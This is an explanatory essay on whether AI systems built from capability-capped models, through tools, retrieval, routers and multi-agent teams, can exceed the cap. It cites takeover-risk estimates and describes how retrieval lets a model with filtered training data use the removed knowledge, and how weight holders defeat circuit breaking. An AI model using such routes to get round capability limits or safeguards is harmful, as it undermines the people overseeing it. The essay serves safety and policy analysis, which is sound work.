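# Can AI systems built from capped models exceed the cap?

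## Capability ceilings and the systems built from capped models

A capability ceiling, or cap, is a limit on how capable an AI model or system may be. Many proposals apply the cap to models, meaning the trained networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. But people seldom use a model by itself. Software supplies it with documents, runs the code it writes, calls it repeatedly and connects it to other models. Models that each stay under the cap might, when combined through such software, do something that none of them can do alone. The system people use could then exceed the cap even though every model in it complies.

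The wish for a ceiling comes from doubts about alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people give them. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, cites those doubts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a reason to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors while no person checks the work. Pausing at human level is attractive because people can still, with effort, check the work of something about as able as they are, but nothing in the technology makes it stop there. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects that artificial systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and form aggregates more effective than any collection of humans. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, notes in *How to pace the US frontier*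 that engineers usually learn from failures, but that a loss of control over very capable AI might be impossible to reverse. The group also thinks that time gained late is worth more than time gained early, since more capable AI can itself help with safety research. Purely as an example, it puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if American companies go at full speed and at about 40% if they must keep their assessed risk under a set threshold. It argues that slowing the American frontier would also slow Chinese developers, who copy from American models and could steal American algorithms, in response to the objection that a country which holds its companies back may lose its lead.

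A capped model is one that its developer keeps below some limit, which can be defined in several ways. The limit can be on training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. It can also be on the score from a set of tests, such as a threshold on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. A developer can also leave out knowledge, so that a generally capable model is never trained on, for example, the literature on making viruses more dangerous. A fourth option is to limit pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model, after its first stage of training, predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, favours it as a measure that developers could share. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, and perplexity is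 e raised to the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. A lower loss means better prediction, so a cap of this kind sets a minimum loss. These caps are not equivalent. Compute is an input to training rather than a measure of the result, so two models trained with equal compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

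### What a model does alone, and what people add to it

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token over a very large body of writing. A second stage, reinforcement learning, then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect this second stage. Models such as the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also learn in that stage to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so even a bare model can do quite a lot in a single response. However, it cannot look anything up. It has only what it absorbed from its training data, up to some date, and what the user gives it. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited. It can write a program but cannot run it, and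 it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next.

A composite system is one or more models together with the software, tools and data through which they work. Each trained model in the system is a component. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated turns. In their work on how much scaffolds matter, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list what a scaffold may handle: access to a terminal, file editing and search; what enters and leaves the context window; prompts and ready-made guides to particular tasks; calls to other models; steps in which a model criticises its own work; and procedures such as majority voting that turn many answers into one.

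A model that only writes text cannot use a tool directly. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI, describes the usual method, function calling. The model writes a request that names a function and supplies the details, for example to get today's weather in a given city. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text. A company can connect its order database or calendar in the same way.

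### One fault in a large program

Suppose an online shop's billing program has about four thousand files, and a few customers report receiving the same discount twice. All of them had changed their subscriptions late in the evening on the last day of a month.

With a bare model, a programmer at the shop describes the complaints and pastes in the file that calculates invoices. The model reasons for a while and proposes checking whether a customer already has a discount before applying one. This is sensible but may be wrong, because the model has seen only one of four thousand files. It cannot check whether the cause lies in another file, and it cannot test the change. The programmer has to run the program, copy the error messages back into the conversation, find the other files the model requests, and keep track from one day to the next of what has been ruled out.

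Now the shop puts the same model into a scaffold, which gives it the complaints, a set of instructions and a list of tools. The model writes a request to search every file for code that touches discounts. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads on its next turn. The model then requests a file, reads it, and requests another. This makes it an agent, which is a model in a scaffold that takes actions in several steps towards a goal.

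One of the agent's tools is retrieval, which searches a store of documents and copies the most relevant passages into the context window. Here it finds a three-year-old note recording that the job that grants monthly discounts runs on a server set to a different time zone. Neither the model's training data nor the invoice file contained that fact. The agent then writes a short script and runs it with its code execution tool. The script creates a made-up customer, changes the subscription at 11:30 p.m. on 31 March, and runs both the discount job and the invoice calculation. The discount appears twice, because the job dates the change to April and the invoice code dates it to March. The bare model's proposal would have hidden the symptom and left wrong dates in the records.

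The agent corrects the dates and runs the test suite, the automatic tests that the shop's programmers maintain. The suite serves as a checker, which is anything that tests whether a proposed answer is right. Two tests fail because the refund code relied on the old dates, so the agent fixes that code too. The exchange is now too long for the context window, so the scaffold has replaced the early part with a summary and keeps the list of discarded explanations in a file as a crude memory.

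For a harder fault, the shop could add an orchestrator, a program or model that assigns work to other models and combines their results. It might send one copy of the model to examine the scheduled jobs and another to examine the database, give the log files to a cheaper model, and have a model from a different developer look for flaws in each proposed repair. Or it might request twenty repairs and keep those that pass the tests. The operator of a composite system is the person or organisation that runs it and controls its resources. Here the operator is the shop, which decides how many copies run, for how long, at what cost, and what they are allowed to change. The company that trained the model may know nothing about the system, and BlueDot Impact warns that neither developers nor policymakers can easily predict what users will build around a model after its release.

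Adding a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine its behaviour. Its training compute and pretraining loss also stay the same. Its training data still has the same gaps, although retrieval can now give the model material on the missing subjects. Of the measures used to cap a model, only a test score could reflect the scaffold's effect, and only if the testers ran the model inside the scaffold.

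### Human level in which skill?

A model's abilities improve unevenly, so the phrase "human level" can mislead by suggesting a single level. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before release, the two models solved two open problems in black hole physics and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Yet Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, none met its standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

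Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shows the spread just as plainly. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) Anthropic found that the model had the strongest hacking abilities of any it had released. It judged that the model could help a person with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. In AI research, it placed the model well below its own researchers and engineers.

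A human-level ceiling must therefore specify which skill it measures. A ceiling that applies once a model reaches expert level in its first important skill forbids models already on sale, while one that applies only when the model reaches that level in the last important skill permits a model far beyond any expert in nearly everything else. The ceiling must also specify which humans to compare the model with. The AI Futures Project, for example, distinguishes AI that fully automates coding from AI that dominates the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and in its worked example the two are a year and a half of full-speed development apart. Aguirre compares AI with larger groups of people when he warns of systems that could supplant companies and nations.

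Uneven capabilities matter for composite systems because software may be able to fill some of the gaps. A model that reasons well but calculates badly improves immediately when given a calculator. It is less obvious how to help a model that plans badly.

### Products that are already composite

A buyer cannot always tell from a product's name whether it is a single model or a composite system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models. Fortune (2025) reported that the system card listed a main model, a smaller and faster one, and "thinking" variants, and that a router inside ChatGPT switched to deeper reasoning when a request needed it. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as how often users switched models manually, and planned to merge the models' abilities into one model later. Other firms now sell routers that choose among competing developers'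 models. According to *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Axios, 2026), these routers may send a simple query to a small model and a complex one to a more expensive model, and each customer decides how much weight to give cost, speed, performance and trust in the provider.

Claude Fable is also a composite system, but its added parts deliberately make it less capable than its best component, at least in the blocked subjects. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains how the safeguards work in Fable 5 and 5.1. Classifiers, which are automated safety checks, examine every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. If they block a request, a less capable model may answer instead,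 Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking techniques. Anthropic's apps show a notice when this happens, but according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, professional testers of Fable 5 could not readily tell which model they were getting, and on one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

OpenAI also distinguishes the model from the system around it. It ran its benchmark tests of safe behaviour on GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards, to make sure the model met the standard unaided. But it attributes the skill that worried it most, finding and exploiting unknown security flaws in well-protected systems, to Astra "with the right tools and access". The same model powers "dots", a line of always-on agents that OpenAI added to the card later in September 2026.

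### What a ceiling could bind

The billing example does not show whether a composite system can exceed a ceiling that each of its components stays under. The agent found a cause that the bare model missed, but a patient programmer might have found it with the same bare model, only more slowly, by passing files and error messages back and forth. Measurement is needed to find out whether composites do things that no capped component could do at all, and in what kinds of work.

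The other question is what the ceiling should apply to. A limit on pretraining loss applies to a model, but a limit could instead apply to a deployed system with all its tools, or to the operator. Existing laws define "model" and "system" in their own ways. Some of the AI Futures Project's options restrict uses or companies rather than the models themselves. One restricts use by letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Another restricts companies by requiring them to devote a minimum share of their computing power, such as 70%, to serving outside customers. If composites add little capability, a ceiling on models may well be enough. If they add a lot, regulators would have to set that ceiling some way below the level they fear, or write rules that cover operators like the shop.

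## What it means for a system to exceed its components

Saying that a system is more capable than its components can mean at least four things, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another. In the notation used here, the components are M₁ to Mₙ and the composite system is S. p(S, t) is the probability that S succeeds at a task t, and P(S) is its average success over all tasks in a test. p(Mᵢ, t) and P(Mᵢ) are the same quantities for a component, and "max" means the highest value among the components.

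One claim is that S beats its best component on average:

P(S) > max P(Mᵢ)

A system can manage this without doing any one thing better than all its components, simply by being good at more things than any of them. It is a different matter to pick a particular task t and claim that S does better on it than every component:

p(S, t) > max p(Mᵢ, t)

Neither claim implies the other, since a system might succeed at one task at which all its components fail and do worse than them at everything else.

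For a cap, what matters is whether S passes the ceiling C while every component stays at or below it:

p(S, t) > C ≥ max p(Mᵢ, t)

If the ceiling limits an average score, P replaces p. A system that exceeds the ceiling in this sense must outperform all its components on whatever the ceiling measures, but a system can double its components' success rate and still be far below C. The inequality also assumes that C is a level of performance. If the limit is instead on training compute or pretraining loss, one must first ask what performance it was meant to prevent.

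The last claim concerns cost. Let b be a budget of money, time or computation, and give the same b to the system and to each component on its own:

p(S, t, b) > max p(Mᵢ, t, b)

Composite systems usually run for longer than a single model does, so beating a single model's short attempt may show only that more computation helps. Only experiments with equal compute budgets can separate the benefit of combining models from the benefit of extra computation. This distinction should matter less to a regulator than it does to an engineer, because a dangerous result is just as dangerous if the system used ten times more computation than it needed.

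### Two models and two skills

Suppose model A succeeds at coding questions 80% of the time and at chemistry questions 40% of the time, and model B has the reverse success rates. An orchestrator sends each question, or each part of a task, to the model that is better at that subject.

| | Coding | Chemistry | Average | Task that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80% | 40% | 60% | 32% |
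| B alone | 40% | 80% | 60% | 32% |
| A and B together | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% |

In the first two columns, the pair has no new skill, since it codes exactly as well as A and does chemistry exactly as well as B. But its average is 20 points above either model's, so it would exceed a 70% cap on the average score.

Real models do complement each other in this way. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared routing methods with the best single model and with an "oracle" that, in hindsight, picks for each question a model that answered it correctly, if any did. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes that benchmark's averages across twenty small models: 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router, 73.1 for using the best model on each dataset, and 91.6 for the oracle. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) puts the oracle 11.4 to 37.2 points above the best single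 model on five benchmarks. On the one benchmark where it took ten answers per model, most of the gap remained. By construction, the oracle never answers a question that every component gets wrong, so its lead comes entirely from choosing well among them, which actual routers do only in part.

Results with newer models are similar, though the evidence is thin. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) ran fourteen models on 294 questions and made a fixed table that assigns a model to each kind of task and language. With these assignments, the models answered 262 questions correctly, compared with 245 for the best single model, and cost $3.33 per run instead of $7.69. But Lee chose the table using the same questions used to evaluate it, and about 5% of the individual results changed when the whole test was repeated with identical settings.

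A group does not automatically beat its best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from organisational psychology. A team has weak synergy if it beats its average member, and strong synergy if it matches or beats its best one. They had teams of four models discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. The team's shortfall relative to its best member, (max P(Mᵢ) − P(S)) / max P(Mᵢ), ranged from 6.3% to 41.1% across five benchmarks. Teams fell short even when told which member was the expert, because they tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's.

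The last column of the table, for tasks that need both skills, is the worrying one for a ceiling. Such a task succeeds only if both parts do, so if the successes are independent, either model alone succeeds 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the time, and the pair succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Suppose a regulator wants no system to succeed at a harmful task of this kind more than half the time, but tests coding and chemistry separately instead of the task itself, and allows up to 85% in each. A, B and the pair all pass, although the pair completes the harmful task 64% of the time. A single model with 80% in both skills would also pass. A stricter rule that no model may exceed 50% in both skills would exclude that model but still allow the pair, because A and B each exceed 50% in only one skill.

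The pair outperforms either model alone on the joint task, however success on the two parts is correlated. A cannot succeed at the joint task more often than at its chemistry part, so its limit is 40%. The pair fails at each part 20% of the time, so it succeeds at least 60% of the time. This assumes that each skill works as well inside the joint task as it does in isolation, and that nothing is lost when one model hands its result to the other.

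The first of those conditions often fails for a model working alone. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 61 models on questions that combine one step of common sense with one of arithmetic, such as working out which tools in a garage are electrical and then how many of them there are. The median model score was nearly 75% for solving both steps separately, but only 42% for the combined question. People showed no such gap, scoring 79% on the separate steps and 83% on the combined question. The gap was smaller for some of the stronger models, so it may have shrunk since, but it suggests that multiplying the success rates for each step overestimates how often a lone model will solve the whole problem.

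Software can sometimes remove the difficulty by separating the steps. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes small models that learned pairs of simple skills separately, such as shifting a row of digits and swapping neighbouring ones. When the models had to apply both skills in one call, their average success rate was at most 7.6%. When a program made two calls and passed the first result to the second, they succeeded 88.2% to 100% of the time. This is a very large gain on a particular task from a single component, but the exercises were artificial and the two methods did not have equal budgets. On the digit tasks, two calls took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as one.

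Whether a system beats every component on a task also depends on what counts as a component. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, and propose recognising it when a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone. In their example, one agent finds news and company filings for a financial report, a second extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and an orchestrator writes the summary. None of these agents could produce the report alone, but mostly because each lacks the others' tools. A single model with all the tools might well produce it, in which case the network exceeds its agents but not the model inside them. A and B are a harder case because no tool can give A all the chemistry that B learned in training.

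### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which an intellect could surpass ours, summarised in the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom's definition of the collective form, as given in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires it to vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Two models that reach 64% on a joint task fall far short of that, but the three forms still help classify what composition adds.

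Collective gains, which come from adding members or organising them better, are the obvious candidate. They are largest where the work splits into parts that can be done in parallel. Adding members speeds up only some work. Ten copies of a model can read ten files at once, but they cannot finish one chain of reasoning ten times sooner. In the reading guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people find it only a bit faster than one. The guide tentatively suggests that a fast single mind could do anything a comparable collective can, by taking the parts in turn and varying its approach. That seems right for copies of one model but wrong for A and B, because running A for longer does not teach it what B knows.

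Opinions divide over quality. Bostrom thinks that each form could eventually produce the others, so a large enough collective might design a better mind. Capped models would do this by training a new model, which a cap on models would also cover if anyone enforced it. It is harder to say whether a collective of ordinary minds can do extraordinary work directly. In the discussion under the reading guide, one commenter argues from the history of science that it mostly cannot. By that commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists rose, so the total hardly changed. Another commenter, who works on graphene, replies that the easy discoveries are gone, since the early experiments were simple and each later one was much harder than the last. Both explanations fit the record, so it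 is weak evidence about what a crowd of capped models could do.

### Kasparov versus the World

Chess is a cleaner test, because a game has a winner and a move is hard to divide into parts. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, played a single game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by vote. The crowd was coordinated, with four young experts recommending moves, players arguing over them on a forum, and volunteers running chess programs. One of the experts, the fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, kept a tree of all the suggested lines and their refutations, and grandmasters sent her ideas. Kasparov won in 62 moves, after four months of play at roughly a day per move.

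Tens of thousands of players, most of them far weaker than Kasparov, did not together make a stronger player, but they came close. On move 10 Krush found a move that appeared in no recorded game, and Kasparov said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game. Later computer analysis showed that the position after move 50 was a draw. The World lost the draw on move 54, when it followed Krush's recommendation over that of another expert, Étienne Bacrot, whose move would have held. The crowd had been offered the right move but had no reliable way to recognise it, and actual routers fall short of the oracle for the same reason. A database that solves such endings exactly would have identified the right move, but none yet existed for positions with seven pieces.

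Later crowds have done somewhat better. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Magnus Carlsen drew with some 143,000 opponents after six and a half weeks, in a variant with shuffled starting positions. Carlsen told Chess.com that the World had played "very, very sound chess", if not the most enterprising (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). A year earlier, Viswanathan Anand had beaten about 70,000 players (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*). Carlsen had also drawn with a crowd at the age of eleven and beaten one in 2014, and Anatoly Karpov beat one easily in 1996. In these six games the crowd drew twice and never won.

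If the ceiling is the best human player, voting crowds have sometimes reached it but not passed it, though they have played far above the level of their typical member. This is evidence against the idea that having many members is enough to produce high quality. It is weaker evidence about work such as software repair, where parts of the task can be done separately and a test suite can reject a bad proposal.

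### Which human?

Kasparov also had some help. He consulted two other players at times, read the World's public forum, and announced a forced win that a chess program had found. A person with a computer and colleagues is also a composite system, so "human level" depends on what the human is allowed to use. For example, any of the 50,000 voters could beat Kasparov by using a current chess program.

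Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including its tools, partly because developers often do not disclose what their systems contain. They concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. To address this, they propose giving the same tools to the people the AI is compared with.

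Tests differ in which tools they let people use. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) allowed its human participants pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, but no search, calculator or code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had professionals work in the same software environment as the AI agents, but discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 24 experts the same AI coder as the tested models, but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best expert on each task to reach comparable results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) went further and let people use the coding assistant Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The AI agent did worse than the stronger of two human attempts on most tasks. These tests used different tasks, so their results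 cannot be compared directly, but an AI clearly has to do more to beat a person who is using AI.

A ceiling defined by what people can do with current AI rises with every new model. In the extreme case, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it. The paper therefore fixes the tools at a date. Its superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It measures human-level general intelligence against roughly the median individual. Nearly everything that a composite of capped models might do falls between those two standards, so a ceiling "at human level" needs to specify the number of people, the time limit and the permitted tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for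 reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, already asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how long they had and what resources they could use.

People can also be part of the system. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as a patchwork general intelligence, in a weaker sense, if it hired human experts for narrow tasks but set the objectives itself. Anyone who sets a ceiling for such a network must decide whether the experts' skill counts as part of the system or as part of the standard it is measured against.

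## Tools, retrieval and code execution around a single model

The simplest composite system combines one trained model with ordinary software, so any gain over that model must come from the software, from outside data or from running the model for longer. The software may contribute exact calculation, knowledge the model lacks, space for notes, or an ability of its own. Some of these improve a capped model's performance much more than others.

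### What the software contributes

A language model does arithmetic by writing it out token by token, with a small chance of error at each step. If it gets each addition right 99.9% of the time, it will correctly total a column of 1,000 invoice amounts only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With code execution, the model can write a three-line program and have the processor do the adding. If the program is correct 95% of the time, so is the total, whether there are a thousand invoices or a million. Code execution therefore helps a lot with work that consists of many exact steps, but it doesn't help when the model has misjudged what to calculate, for example by using the wrong tax rate.

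Retrieval supplies facts. The software usually splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. It converts the model's query in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. A model may lack a fact because it is private, like the shop's note about time zones, too recent, so rare that the model didn't learn it in training, or deliberately removed by the developer. In every case, the model has to recognize that it needs information, write a query that will find it, and interpret the results.

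An external memory lets a model work on tasks too long for its context window, since even a window of a million tokens fills up during weeks of work. Notes in files, like those of the shop's agent, keep exact values, but they help only if the model opens them. Summaries stay in the context window, but they lose detail, and the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear which details will matter.

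### A specialist above the ceiling

A program can also supply an ability that the model lacks. A language model that plays chess like a beginner can pass each position to a chess engine, copy out the reply and beat any human player. The model needs little skill beyond writing down positions, so a cap on its own chess skill doesn't weaken the system. Similarly, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, can supply structures to a model that can't predict how a chain of amino acids will fold, which biologists can't work out by eye either.

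Whether a language model that calls a chess engine exceeds its components depends on whether the engine counts as one. If it does, the system plays chess no better than the engine alone. If the cap applies only to language models, the system exceeds it while every model the rule covers complies. A cap on models could cover AlphaFold, which is a trained network, but not an older chess engine that searches through moves using hand-written rules. Limiting every program to human level would ban pocket calculators, which exceed people at arithmetic, so regulators will presumably have to allow narrow programs above the cap and worry about what a general model does with them.

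Suppose a research task requires a good plan and an accurate protein structure. The model plans well 50% of the time but gets the structure right only 1% of the time. A structure predictor gets it right 90% of the time but cannot plan. If successes are independent and the handover is clean, as assumed for models A and B earlier, the model alone succeeds 0.5% of the time and the predictor alone never succeeds. Together they succeed 45% of the time, which is ninety times the model's rate. Even a perfect predictor would raise this only to 50%, because the model still does the planning. A cap on the model therefore still limits the system in any skill that no tool supplies.

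### Any program, but which one?

A language model that reads a bounded amount of text, and always gives the same reply to the same input, could in theory be replaced by a very large lookup table, because it can receive only finitely many inputs. Computer scientists call such a machine a finite automaton. It cannot do some simple tasks for inputs of every length, such as checking that all the brackets in an expression match. A universal computer, by contrast, can carry out any algorithm, given enough time and memory. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proved that an existing language model becomes universal once it has an external memory.

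The model is Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged. The memory is a table of names and values. In each cycle, a small program fetches the text stored under the name "op", fills in any values that the text refers to, and sends the result to the model as a prompt. It then searches the model's reply for assignments, such as setting a value to 1 or adding 1 to it, and writes them into the table. One of the assignments changes "op" and so selects the next prompt. The cycle repeats until "op" contains the word "halt". Schuurmans kept the surrounding program as weak as possible, using nothing more powerful than text pattern matching, because a stronger program might have been universal by itself.

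In the proof, this arrangement imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along a tape of symbols one square at a time. At each step, it looks up its current state and the symbol under it in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Schuurmans chose U₁₅,₂, which has only 15 states and two symbols but can imitate any other Turing machine if given the right starting tape. Its table has 30 entries, but one state treats both symbols alike, so there are only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans switched off the model's randomness, ran all 29 and got the correct reply each time. If every possible step is correct, then by induction a run of any length is correct too.

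A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), shows that the external memory is unnecessary in principle. A model that can generate text without limit can use that text as its memory, organised as a circular queue, and simulate a universal Turing machine unaided.

Arguments from computability therefore cannot put a ceiling on a composite system. With enough external memory, a capped model can in principle run any program that an uncapped one can. It could even work through a stronger model's calculations step by step, if it had that model's weights. The same is true of a cheap microchip, or of a patient clerk with a rule book and unlimited paper, so this is less alarming than it sounds. Schuurmans did the difficult part by hand, writing fifteen carefully worded instructions, and anyone who used the machine for a real task would also have to put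 the right program in its memory. Such a program exists for every computable task, but the theorem gives no way to find it. Blind search is hopeless because there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits (a few dozen characters), and the searcher would also need some way to recognise the right one.

The experiment also shows that a system that could in theory run any program can still fail at basic instructions. Some language models failed the exercise, and the prompts worked only in a terse form that people find hard to read. Schuurmans could not get the model to follow "if, then, else" reliably, so the instructions use only "if, then". Models now write long programs well, but they are still weak at choosing what to attempt. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts in chemical and biological work, partly because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement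 was poor and it made mistakes that take real expertise to catch. Tools for calculation and storage do not help much with these problems.

### Whether removed knowledge stays removed

When a developer limits a model by leaving a subject out of its training, retrieval is the obvious way around the limit. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, limited its Kimi K3.1 Pro this way in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed data about cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, while trying to keep general coding skill. The company did not want to publish weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability.

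The data cuts modestly weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability but left it far stronger than that of its predecessor, Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%, so the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. K3 had solved only 33.3%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more post-training, across hundreds of kinds of task. Hacking ability most likely improved along with general skill at coding and at long tasks, which nobody had removed.

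The two versions differ in training data, so comparing them cannot show how much of the lost ability a search tool would restore. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. The researchers trained small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first filtered out documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% to 9% of the total. A gentler version passed some of these documents to a second, trained filter, which restored the harmless ones. On tests of related but harmless knowledge, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and close to random guessing when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On everything else, they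 did about as well as the unfiltered model. Their ignorance also withstood further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues then had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They tested their own models on a "closed-book" version, which showed only the question, and an "open-book" version, which also showed the abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version because they could still read and use the facts that filtering had removed from their training data. So if a cap depends on keeping knowledge out of a model's training, the model can comply with the cap while a system that lets it look up that knowledge does not.

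The result could understate or overstate what retrieval can do. The researchers asked for questions that would be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, and they supplied the right abstract each time, so the models never had to search, judge sources or combine them. Current models can do those things, and they read far better than a 6.9-billion-parameter model from 2025. But facts are the easiest kind of knowledge to supply. Moonshot also removed practice tasks, and reading a manual does not give a person the skill of someone who has done the job for years. The experiment did not test how far that holds for models.

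O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to their own worry. If a search tool can find the information, a person could use it without the model, so the model adds little. This is right when the answer is in a single abstract, but less convincing when the relevant material is spread over hundreds of papers, because the model can read and connect them faster than a person.

Circuit breaking, an extra stage of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen subject, did stop the filtered models from using the abstracts. But this defence also failed when testers could both retrain the model and give it the text, as anyone who holds the weights can. How well these defences work therefore depends largely on who runs the system. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer who keeps the weights private could connect a filtered model to a sensitive database only for trusted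 users. Anthropic could do this with Claude Opus 5, whose weights it keeps private. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of the model's training, and its safety checks, like those on Fable 5, also cover whatever the model retrieves. Moonshot cannot restrict an open-weight model this way, because whoever downloads it decides what to connect it to.

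### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023 Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to put a size on the benefit of tools and scaffolds. Different tests use different units, and five points on one may be worth more than five on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* therefore converts every improvement into training compute. Suppose a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C reaches performance p, and the same model with some enhancement reaches p*. Let C′ be the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*. Then

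compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that, on a given test, the enhanced model does as well as a plain one trained with five times the compute. So if an operator adds tools with a gain of 20 to a model trained at the limit of a training compute cap, the system performs on that test like a plain model trained with twenty times the limit.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running experiments, for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. Each case gives a lower bound on the enhancement's gain, measured in training compute. For example, Toolformer was a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat the plain version of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and used about 20 times as much training compute,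 so the gain on those tests is above 20. On general question answering, the largest model it beat had used only 7 times as much training compute as Toolformer.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | unchanged |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | above 13 on question answering | unchanged |
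| Retrieval of similar text | above 43 on one dataset, lower on others | up to 1.1 times |
| Prompt to reason step by step | above 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | above 10 on a coding test | about 80 times |

Most of the gains in the survey exceed 5, and many exceed 20. The largest, above 3,900, came from training a model on examples of people following instructions. That figure measures only skill at following instructions, and the same training gave no gain on many other language tests.

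Figures that large are partly a result of the unit, because the same improvement in score converts to a larger compute-equivalent gain on tests where scores rise more slowly with training compute. If performance rises by s points for every tenfold increase in training compute, an improvement of Δ points equals a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(Δ/s). An eight-point improvement is therefore a gain of about 6 times on a test where s is 10, and 100 times on a test where s is 4.

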